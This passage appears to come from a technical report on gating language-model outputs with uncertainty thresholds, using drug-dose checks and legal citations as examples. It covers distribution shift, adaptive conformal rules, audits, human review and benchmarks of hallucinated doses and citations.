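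Mohandas goes further and tries to give a guarantee for each question. The method samples answers to the same question, checks each one, and answers the user only if it can show that the error rate for that question is below a limit. By its formula, showing that the rate is below 1% with 90% confidence would take about 28,800 sampled answers with no errors. The method also needs a way to check every sampled answer, and a hospital that had one could use it to check the dose on the form directly.

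## Whether a threshold still holds in use

A hospital chooses its threshold on labelled doses from the past and applies it to doses that come later. Every guarantee for the threshold assumes that both come from the same source, so that nobody could tell from the data which cases came first. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. A difference between the two sets of cases is called distribution shift, and ordinary events can cause it:

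- The provider updates the model, or a developer rewords the prompt, and the same forms get different answers and scores.
- A developer changes the schema, which changes the token probabilities and how often repeated answers agree.
- The mix of questions changes, for example when a hospital opens a children's ward.
- A new drug comes onto the market, or a court overrules an old decision, and the model answers from outdated training data.

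Even a small change in the mix of copied and calculated doses can make the gate miss its 3% target. In the earlier example, 1% of the released copied doses and 20% of the released calculated ones were wrong, so the overall error rate exceeds 3% once calculated doses make up more than 10.5% of those released. If they reach 30%, the error rate is 6.7%, although the model and the detector have not changed.

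If the team knows in advance about a new model version, prompt or schema, it can run the new version on the old calibration forms before switching. It already has the correct doses for those forms, so a program can label the new answers and pharmacists have little to do. A new drug, however, needs new labelled forms.

A threshold can miss its target even if the data hasn't changed. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) gives another possible reason, that the uncertainty score is sensitive to the choice of threshold. A hospital can check by testing the threshold on new cases like those used to set it. If it misses the target there too, the problem is the score or the calibration rather than a change in the cases.

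### Moving a threshold to new data

Kotte tested fixed thresholds under three kinds of change. In one test, he kept each dataset in its original order, calibrated on the first 60% and tested on the rest. The thresholds missed their target in 15 of 25 configurations. In another, he made the data harder by repeating the outputs with above-median error up to three times, and the share of failures rose from 8% to 56%. Both results come from his earlier software, whose thresholds often missed their targets even without such changes, so the rise in the second test is better evidence of the effect of change than the 15 failures in the first.

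The hardest test moved thresholds from one dataset to another: news to social media posts, news to Wikipedia, and trivia to real search queries. With a target of 10%, fixed thresholds failed on 14 of 16 transfers, and the two that passed released almost no outputs.

These failures are less surprising given that the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data. To meet a 10% error target, any gate would have had to hold back at least a third of the outputs, and over 80% in the worst case. The thresholds also had no valid guarantee before the shift, because Kotte's corrected procedure couldn't certify any configuration for names or trivia at 10%. The experiment shows how badly a gate can fail on much harder material, but not how well a certified threshold works after a smaller change, such as a rise in the base error rate from 3% to 5%.

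### Adjusting the threshold after each error

An adaptive gate changes its threshold as it learns which outputs were wrong. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed such a rule for methods that output a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one at a chosen rate. After each miss, the next set gets larger. For a gate that releases outputs with an uncertainty score of at most τ, the equivalent is

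new τ = τ + γ(α − err),

where α is the target and γ is the step size. The value of err is 1 if the gate released a wrong output and 0 otherwise.

With a target of 1% and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, each released error lowers τ by 0.00495. Every other dose raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 of them to offset one released error. The threshold stays around the same level only if 1% of all doses are both wrong and released. The residual error rate is above 1% whenever the gate holds some doses.

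Gibbs and Candès prove that, however the data change, the average rate of misses over T cases differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the initial setting. If that is 1%, the limit is 20 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.2 points after 100,000. A similar limit applies to how far a gate's average can exceed its target. It is a promise about the long run, and a gate can keep it while being too loose in one month and too strict in the next.

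This is why the rule suits gradual change. If the right threshold drifts down slowly, occasional errors are enough for the rule to keep up. If a new model version requires τ to drop from 0.5 to 0.2 overnight, the gate must release at least 61 wrong doses before τ gets there. A step size of 0.05 would cut this to seven, but a single chance error would then move the threshold by 0.05. According to Gibbs and Candès, the best step size in theory grows with the square root of the speed of change, but nobody knows that speed in advance.

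They also gave a guarantee for shorter periods, but it needs stronger assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three, including that the size of the shift is known, and says none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It offers a method that doesn't need them.

In the original tests on stock market volatility, the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks. The fixed method clearly failed on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a stock's actual volatility was known soon after each prediction, so the adaptive method learned from every one.

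### Why Kotte's adaptive gate failed

Kotte reports that an adaptive gate cut failures from 15 of 25 to one on data in their original order, and kept them below 12% when he made the data harder. But in transfers between datasets, the gate failed 14 times out of 16, like the fixed thresholds, at all seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The table shows two of the six models at a step size of 0.01.

| Transfer | Model | Base error on new data | Residual error, fixed | Residual error, adaptive | Held by adaptive gate |
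|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News to social media | Qwen2.5 14B | 45% | 37% | 43% | 10% |
| News to social media | Ministral 8B | 44% | 19% | 14% | 75% |
| News to Wikipedia | Qwen2.5 14B | 51% | 54% | 51% | 5% |
| News to Wikipedia | Ministral 8B | 54% | 27% | 19% | 92% |
| Trivia to search queries | Qwen2.5 14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 8% |
| Trivia to search queries | Ministral 8B | 79% | 39% | 34% | 91% |

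Kotte's gate kept releasing 92% of its outputs when 73% of them were wrong, probably because the update rule in the paper has a reversed sign. The gate releases outputs whose confidence is at or above a threshold, so it should raise the threshold after a released error to become stricter. The rule instead lowers the threshold after a released error, so the gate releases more, and raises it after each held output, so the gate holds more.

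A rule like that pushes the gate towards holding either very few outputs or most of them. In 13 of the 16 transfers, it held at most 10% or at least 75%. Larger steps also reduced the average share held from 59% to 26%, although, given the data, it should have risen.

If the software used the rule as printed, the 14 failures are weak evidence about the rule that Gibbs and Candès proposed, and the good results under gradual change are also hard to interpret. Even a correct rule would have had to hold back a large share of the outputs, because the new data were so much harder.

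### Learning only from released outputs

Adaptive rules need feedback on which released outputs were wrong. In some systems this feedback arrives unprompted, for example when a supplier complains about a wrong payment. Kotte proves that a gate can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the outputs it releases. Each output must be released or withheld before there is any feedback on it. Unless the gate releases nothing, its first released output could therefore be wrong, which would make its error rate 100% at that point.

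Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives the correct answer for every output, including the held ones. For each possible threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the error rate of all past outputs that would have passed, and it releases an output only if the output passes a threshold whose bound is below the target. On the 16 transfers, the error rate never exceeded the target, but the monitor held essentially every output.

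The monitor released more records on easier data. With Qwen2.5 14B on JSON extraction and a target of 10%, it released 388 of 600, none of them wrong. It held the other 212 even though the model made almost no mistakes on this task, because the monitor needs many correct records before it can certify a threshold.

Because the monitor receives every answer, it can evaluate a threshold without releasing any outputs. In the worst case, the next outputs it releases after a sudden change could still all be wrong, because it must decide whether to release each output before receiving the answer. Its guarantee covers the average over all outputs that have passed a threshold so far, including those it held.

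A hospital that sends held doses to a pharmacist has the opposite problem, because it learns whether the held doses were correct but nobody checks the released ones. An adaptive rule would count each unnoticed error as a correct dose and loosen the threshold. If only one in five released errors were noticed, a gate with a 1% target would drift towards a true error rate of 5%. At the hospital whose model gets 5% of doses wrong, the gate would end up releasing every dose.

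*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies systems that never see the right answer and get only partial feedback, such as a user's verdict on a response. Its method is meant to control the error rate among answered questions over a set period. The method could suit a service whose users can recognise a wrong answer, but patients often can't tell whether a dose is right.

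### Auditing released and held outputs

Random audits can't prevent the worst case, but they let users measure the error rate instead of assuming it. The hospital needs to check a random sample of released doses. A pharmacist who sees only the held doses finds 35 errors but can't know whether the detector missed 15 or 150 more.

The hospital also needs a random sample of held doses, checked by a second person who doesn't see the first reviewer's decision. This reveals errors the first reviewer missed and shows how many correct doses the gate is holding. Since these doses score above the threshold, the results also help the hospital judge whether it could safely raise the threshold. The two samples together give an estimate of the detector's recall.

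Audits detect changes slowly when errors are rare. Suppose the hospital releases 870 doses a week and audits 100 of them, and a model update raises the residual error rate from 0.5% to 2%. If three or more errors in one audit trigger an investigation, a false alarm occurs in only 1.4% of normal weeks. But after the update, each audit has only a 32% chance of triggering one, so discovery takes about three weeks on average. By then the gate has released around 50 wrong doses. Combining results from several weeks helps detect smaller changes, and larger audits help detect changes of any size.

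Teams can also monitor the scores themselves, which requires no labeled data. If coverage suddenly drops from 87% to 75%, something has changed. Stable scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a dose can keep its low uncertainty score after it becomes outdated. New drug labels and court decisions should therefore trigger an audit of the affected fields.

### When only the mix of questions changes

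A team can adjust to a new mix of familiar questions without new labels. Suppose a threshold catches 98% of errors in one subject and 82% in another. Its recall is 90% when errors are split evenly between the two subjects, but drops to 84% when nine in ten errors come from the second.

Wang and colleagues' subject weighting can correct for this. In one typical setting on images, with a target of 90%, it reduced the standard deviation of the success rate across different mixes from 0.026 to 0.009. The improvement was smaller when the mixes differed less.

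Their test on short answers used a version that needs no subject labels but comes without a proof:

1. Collect calibration questions that the model answered wrongly.
2. Turn each of these questions, and the new one, into a vector.
3. Keep the calibration questions most similar to the new one, and give more weight to the closest.
4. Set the threshold for the new question so that it catches the target share of these weighted errors.

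They tried this with Llama-3-8B on 100 random mixes of TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Average recall was roughly on target even with the fixed threshold, so the benefit of the adjustment was that recall varied less between mixes.

Trivia and mathematics problems are easy to tell apart, which probably helped. On a hospital form, a copied dose and a calculated dose may come from almost identical prompts, so similarity could fail to separate them. A field that records where each dose came from would separate them better. The method also assumes that the calibration set already includes every kind of question, which isn't true for questions about a new drug. Because the method controls only recall, the number of correct answers it flags can still change.

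### The people who review held outputs

Calculations for a gate usually treat an output held for review as safe. Kotte's adaptive gate, for example, counts it as zero error. In practice, a wrong output that is held is safe only if the reviewer notices the error and corrects it.

Reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. If each check takes three minutes, reviewing the 130 doses flagged out of 1,000 takes six and a half hours, including nearly five hours on correct doses. This works out to 11 minutes of review per flagged error. If the model improves so that only 0.5% of its doses are wrong, the review time per flagged error rises to 88 minutes.

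If q is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, R is the detector's recall and π is the base error rate, the share of all doses that reach patients wrong is

π(1 − Rq).

For the hospital with a base error rate of 5% and a recall of 70%, this gives the following.

| Flagged errors corrected | Wrong doses given per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 80% | 22 |
| 50% | about 33 |
| 20% | 43 |

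The share of errors removed is the detector's recall (R) multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects (q), so a better detector can't make up for poor review. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% requires Rq to be at least 98%, so even if the detector flagged every error, the reviewer would have to correct at least 98% of them. The formula also leaves out correct doses that the reviewer changes by mistake.

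Lowering the threshold to flag more doses can therefore let more errors through. Suppose the gate flags 130 of every 1,000 doses and the reviewer corrects 90% of the errors among them, which leaves about 19 wrong doses. A lower threshold raises recall to 90% but also lengthens the queue to 400 doses. If the reviewer hurries and corrects only 60% of the flagged errors, 23 wrong doses remain.

Prescribing software has the same problem with its warnings about doses and drug interactions, which clinicians often override. But a high override rate doesn't show that they are careless. With the hospital's detector, a pharmacist who never made a mistake would override 73% of the flags, and about 97% at the lower base error rate. Someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would override 100%, which is hard to tell apart from 97%. The hospital has to check a sample of the overridden flags to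 find out which is happening.

It can also measure q directly by adding known errors to the review queue, then removing any missed ones before they reach a patient. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because an absurd dose is easier to spot than a plausible one.

A reviewer who sees the model's dose next to a high confidence score may accept it without working out the answer. This risk is greatest in audits of released doses, since all of them have low uncertainty scores. Hiding the score adds no work for the reviewer. Asking the reviewer to enter a dose before seeing the model's answer takes longer but gives a more independent check, and a hospital could do this for the audit samples alone.

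## What has been measured on drug doses and legal citations

Most of the evidence so far comes from trivia, biographies and general questions. The results on BioASQ and HealthBench concern medicine, but neither measures dose errors. A few studies test doses or citations directly, but most of these test whether a model gives or checks answers correctly. Only a few test whether the model's uncertainty reveals its mistakes.

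### What makes a dose correct

Whether a dose is correct depends on the product, the patient and the doses already taken. Kousar and colleagues based DoseBench, a set of 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, on the labels of three products sold in the United States.

| Product | Single dose | Wait between doses | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (paracetamol) | 650 mg | 4–6 hours | 3,250 mg |
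| Tylenol Extra Strength (paracetamol) | 1,000 mg | 6 hours | 3,000 mg |
| Advil (ibuprofen) | 200 mg, or 400 mg if 200 mg does not work | 4–6 hours | 1,200 mg |

A 1,000 mg dose of Extra Strength Tylenol is correct six hours after the last one but wrong after four. Three doses in 24 hours reach the product's limit of 3,000 mg. A fourth would bring the total to 4,000 mg, which exceeds that limit but not the general daily maximum for paracetamol. The total covers the 24 hours up to the proposed dose, so it doesn't reset at midnight.

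The correct label for each question is "no" if the dose breaks a rule on every reasonable reading of the question, "yes" if the dose passes every check, and "ambiguous" if a missing fact could change the answer or the question needs clinical judgement. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol but didn't say when they had taken the first 500 mg, so a model can't safely answer yes or no. Two annotators labelled the questions separately and agreed on 222 of the 230.

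The labels assume an otherwise healthy adult, so they show whether a dose follows the product's rules, not whether it is safe for a particular patient. The task is also easier than filling in a dose field, because the model only has to approve or reject a proposed dose.

### Accuracy and false approvals

Each of the eight models answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its final one.

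| Model | Prohibited doses approved | Accuracy | Agreement among the five answers | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 54.8% | 93.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 62.2% | 87.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 53.0% | 82.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 49.6% | 80.5% | 19.0% |
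| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 44.8% | 85.1% | 7.1% |

Answering "no" to everything would score 49.6%. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance. The differences in false approvals are much larger. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini are almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses.

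Even a low rate of false approvals can make a model's approvals unreliable. GPT-5.6-terra approved 38 of the 74 permitted doses and 17 of the 114 prohibited ones. It may also have approved up to nine ambiguous ones, so between 31% and 41% of its approvals were wrong. Both newer OpenAI models ran with reasoning set to "none", so they might do better with it on.

An answer of "ambiguous" works like a hold and can likewise reduce coverage. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check the strength, timing, earlier doses and missing facts, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but mainly because the reminder made it nearly useless, with correct answers to only 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite one.

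Supplying the drug facts raised every model's accuracy but did not reliably prevent false approvals. The false-approval rate fell for three models, rose for three and stayed the same for two. Six models also became worse at recognising ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.4-mini's recognition rate dropped from 69.0% to 33.3%. The label gives the required wait between doses, but not when the person took their last dose.

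### Confidence and agreement on doses

In DoseBench, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini gave a 9 both when it approved the 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol described earlier and when it correctly rejected a 1,500 mg dose. Across the eight models, average confidence was only 0.1 to 1.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Kousar and colleagues also asked the five open models to answer with a single letter and recorded the probability each model gave that letter. A letter has no alternative spellings or units, so uncertainty about format can't explain a poor result. Qwen2.5-32B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 0.96 when it was right and 0.95 when it was wrong.

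Kousar and colleagues report calibration as the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 for stated confidence and from 0.33 to 0.45 for the letter probabilities, so a hospital can't treat a stated confidence of 90% as a 10% chance of error. Calibration error doesn't measure how well the scores rank wrong answers below right ones, because scores can all be far too high and still be lower for wrong answers. The small differences between the averages suggest weak ranking, but the paper doesn't report an AUROC.

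The agreement figures also show how a gate based on repeated answers would do. If the five answers to a question are not unanimous, at most four of them can agree, so agreement on that question is at most 80%. If a share u of the questions gets unanimous answers, then

average agreement ≤ u + 0.8(1 − u).

GPT-5.6-terra's average agreement was 93.6%, so it must have given the same answer all five times on at least 68% of questions. Its final answer was right on only 54.8% of questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer five times on at least 13.2% of all questions. At least 19% of its unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

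The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that the model's answers were unanimous every time it was right. Semantic entropy would give all these errors its lowest possible score. The models answered at temperature 0.7. A higher temperature would probably produce more disagreement on both right and wrong answers.

### Questions with a missing fact

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, tested whether a detector can identify an ambiguous medical question before the model answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical datasets to make them vague by leaving out details, using less specific words or adding mild contradictions. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three datasets and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

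| Score | AUROC for telling vague questions from clear ones |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.89–1.00 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.44–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45–0.62 |

The test concerned vague questions, so the low figures for semantic entropy don't mean that it failed at its usual task of detecting wrong answers. The figures do show that a model's answers to a vague question can be about as consistent as its answers to a clear one, possibly because the model assumes the same missing fact each time. For example, when asked whether it is safe to take another dose, it might always assume that the last one was six hours ago.

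The probe's near-perfect results probably overstate its accuracy. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording. The probe also did well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but GPT-4o had rewritten those questions too. A stronger test would use vague questions from real people, such as the ambiguous ones in DoseBench.

Liu and colleagues also simulated asking the user to clarify, by replacing each question the probe flagged as vague with its original clear version. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. But every question in the experiment was vague, so the experiment didn't penalize false alarms, and a system that always asked for clarification would probably have done about as well. Even with the clarifications, the models were wrong on 24% to 59% of questions, depending on the model and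 dataset, and a hospital would still need to detect those errors.

The probe evaluates only how a question is worded, so it can't detect a false fact in a clearly worded question, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, it would miss an outdated weight on a form because no information appears to be missing.

### How a citation can be wrong

A cited case may not exist, may be real but cited with the wrong volume or page, or may not support the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses real court filings to divide these errors into finer categories, with a separate one for altered quotations.

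| Error | Example | What is needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A volume and page that lead nowhere | A complete database of cases |
| The name and location do not match | *Boone v. Vinson* at the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick* | A database that links names to locations |
| The page within the case is wrong | Page 511 instead of 514 | The decision with its official page numbers |
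| The quotation is altered | "Exclusions" in place of "carve-outs" | The text of the decision |
| The case does not support the claim | A claim about defamation that the decision never discusses | Someone or something to read and interpret the decision |

A citation lookup must compare case names as well as volume and page numbers. The volume and page in the invented *Varghese* citation belong to a real case, so a program that checked only those numbers would accept it.

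Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer citations by giving 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checking more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include only nonexistent cases and case names that don't match the cited location, not real cases cited for the wrong point.

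If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one of these errors at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document and to cite less famous cases, which take more work to check.

### Finding bad citations with a lookup agent

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. One thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided. The benchmark has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them wrong.

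They tested language models on their own and as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The table shows results for GPT-5 and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without lookup | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with lookup | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with lookup | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

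The system with the best F1 missed 37% of the errors. Which agent would work better as a gate depends on how many correct citations a firm can tolerate being held. A rough comparison assumes that each flag concerns one citation and that the test excerpts have the same mix of right and wrong citations as the whole benchmark. The false positive rate is then about 6% for Claude Code and 40% for GPT-5. At GPT-5.1's error rate, about 66 of 1,000 citations would be wrong, and the two agents would produce the following results.

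| Agent used as a gate | Citations held | Wrong citations released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with lookup | 430 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Claude Code with lookup | 101 | 25 | 2.7% |

Both agents would probably catch more of GPT-5.1's errors than this, because the 6.57% includes only invented and mismatched cases. With lookup, every model in the study except the smallest found more than 80% of those cases. Some of the alarms counted as false were also correct, since the agents found over ten typing errors lawyers had made in the original briefs.

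Wrong page references were the hardest errors to find. With lookup, GPT-5 caught 52.8% of them, compared with 83.2% of misrepresented decisions and 95.2% of altered quotations. Liu and colleagues call misrepresentation the hardest type in their conclusion, but recall was lowest for page references. This was partly because about a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Many official page numbers are available only in commercial databases.

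The GPT-5 agent also hit its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. This experiment provides no evidence about uncertainty scores, because the agents judged citations that other people or models had written.

### A citation missing from the database

A database can confirm that a case exists, but a missing record is weaker evidence that the case was invented. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before classifying a citation.

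*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how strongly gaps like these can affect a measured error rate. Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the statutes they cited appeared in a database of citations from court decisions, then checked the same answers against a much larger version of the database.

| | Smaller database | Larger database |
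|---|---|---|
| Court decisions covered | about 33,000 | 58.5 million |
| Statute provisions listed | 21,736 | 316,899 |
| Citations counted as hallucinated | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

The smaller database flagged 54 citations, all to real statute articles. The larger one flagged four. Two gave article numbers beyond the end of the cited code, and one was to a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't tell whether the fourth was invented, repealed or missing from the official register.

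The ranking of the models changed with the database too. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked the most reliable against the smaller database and Amazon's Nova Pro against the larger one, although the differences between models were never statistically significant. A firm comparing two models against an incomplete database could choose one only because the database covers more of the statutes it cites.

Ovcharov works for a company that runs a legal AI service, and the paper corrects claims from its first version. Routine updates overwrote the smaller database, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison exactly. However, Ovcharov's random samples of the larger database reproduced the earlier scores to within 0.018, which supports the explanation that coverage caused the difference.

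The study covers statutes, and case citations have more parts that can be wrong. For both, if a firm's gate holds every citation missing from its database, the false positive rate depends on the database's coverage. The firm can measure that rate by looking up a sample of citations it knows are correct.

### Whether the case supports the claim

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a real case supports a given statement. Its benchmark, PARCEL, is built from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. It contains 3,396 short statements of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. About a quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it and a quarter are about something it doesn't mention. Seven models read each full decision and classified the statements.

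Accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted statements as supported but 15.4% of the unmentioned ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of the unmentioned statements. The models did worst on statements that brought in a relevant precedent the decision never cites, classifying only 72% of them correctly. Such statements resemble the citations that models invent.

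The same models wrongly rejected 2.2% of supported statements. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 statements and 50 of them (5%) are about something the cited decision doesn't mention. An average model from this test would let through about eight of those 50 and reject about 21 of the 950 supported statements, leaving an error rate of about 0.8%. The hospital's detector, starting from the same 5% error rate, left 1.7%.

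These results may be optimistic. A language model wrote the statements, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the most accurate model in the test. Some of the supposed errors are also debatable. For example, one statement said an appeal was about leaving the scene of an accident. The benchmark's label was "not found" because the decision gave only the section number of that offence, but most of the models accepted the statement, and a lawyer might too.

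Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on the same statement in only eight cases. But four or more models were wrong on 158 statements (4.7%), so a majority vote could be wrong more often than the best model alone, which was wrong on about 3%. Combining only the strongest models might do better. Demir and Canbaz did not test uncertainty scores and leave them to future work.

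### Uncertainty scores on legal questions

*Large Legal Fictions*, by Dahl and colleagues (2024), measured hallucinations about US case law. Demir and Canbaz call it the first systematic study of legal hallucinations and report its finding that models often could not reliably recognise their own hallucinations. In one of its tasks, a model received a case's citation and year and had to state the main point the court decided.

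The 300 model-written statements in Liu and colleagues' benchmark come from this task. Dahl and colleagues had labelled them by comparing two model outputs, which misses any error that both outputs share. Liu and colleagues therefore checked all 300 by hand against the commercial database Westlaw and found that 42 were not hallucinated. At this 86% error rate, if a detector flagged 90% of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones, about 41% of the statements it did not flag would still be wrong.

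*Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models* (Dang, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports results for uncertainty scores on two sets of legal questions. The first has 500 short questions on points such as the year of a decision, and the second has 300 questions about supplied documents.

| Score | AUROC, short questions | AUROC, supplied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.85 |
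| Self-consistency | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | 0.70 | 0.62 |

These would be good results for semantic entropy, but there are reasons not to rely on them. Other tables in the dissertation are labelled as hypothetical, fictional or based on fabricated data. The table with these AUROCs has no such label, but the dissertation describes the second dataset as questions about court cases in one chapter and about commercial contracts in another.

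The figures in a worked example are also inconsistent. Five sampled answers reportedly gave at least three different years, with an entropy of about 1.09 bits, but five answers split over three years would give either 1.37 or 1.52 bits.

Dang also proposes a detector that combines entropy, attention and hidden states. To get wrong answers to test it on, he removed the contract from the prompt, and he treated answers written with the contract as correct. A detector could separate the two groups just by detecting whether the prompt included the contract. A law firm, however, needs to find the wrong answers among those a model gives when the contract is in the prompt.

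Even if the AUROCs hold up, they were measured on answers to legal questions, not on citations in a brief. A direct test would have a model write citations from memory, then score the name, volume and page separately and check each against a complete database.

### Lookup first, then the gate

Looking up a citation can catch an invented case even if the model names it in every sample, because the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A range check does the same for doses. With a limit of 1,000 mg, it would stop the 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol that GPT-4o-mini approved with 9 out of 10 confidence. Where a reliable reference exists, it makes sense to use these checks before any uncertainty score.

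Checking that a dose is within the allowed range can't catch a 1,000 mg dose given too soon after the last one, or a 500 mg dose given to a patient who should get 250 mg when both are in range. A fuller check needs the product, the strength, the amount and the time of earlier doses. Kousar and colleagues' rule checker had to find these details in ordinary prose. It couldn't read 189 of the 230 questions, and timing was the problem in 162 of those.

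Even on the 38 questions it could process, it was right only 13 times. Its design may partly explain this. It checked the waiting time and the 24-hour total but not the size of a single dose. For the next dose, it used the label's recommended amount, where there was one, instead of the amount the person proposed.

This kind of check is easier with a form that has separate fields for the product, strength, amount and time of the last dose. A program can then apply the label's rules directly and hold the form if a required field is blank. When a designer can foresee which facts might be missing, this is simpler than training a probe to recognise vague questions. The check still depends on the values entered, so a wrong time copied from the chart can make a prohibited dose look permitted.

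An uncertainty score can add something where these checks give no answer:

- If a case is missing from the database, repeated answers may help show whether the model invented it. Names and volumes that change from sample to sample suggest that it did. Stable ones are weaker evidence that the case is real.
- If the database has no page numbers, disagreement between samples can show which page references to check first.
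- If two doses are both in range and the prescription is hard to read, the probabilities may show that the model was choosing between them.
- If each search costs money, the score can help decide which to run first. Liu and colleagues put the price of some commercial searches at up to $100.

A lawyer still has to check every citation, so in a law firm the score only sets the order of work.

The score will probably catch a smaller share of errors after a lookup than tests on all errors suggest, because the lookup removes many of the errors the score detects most easily. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong citations. In 60 the case is invented, and in 40 it is real but doesn't support the claim. If the score flags 80% of the invented ones and 20% of the others, its recall is 56%. If a complete database catches all 60 invented cases first, the score flags only eight of the remaining 40, a recall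 of 20%. A team that uses both should therefore measure the score's recall and choose its threshold on items that have already passed the lookup or the range check.
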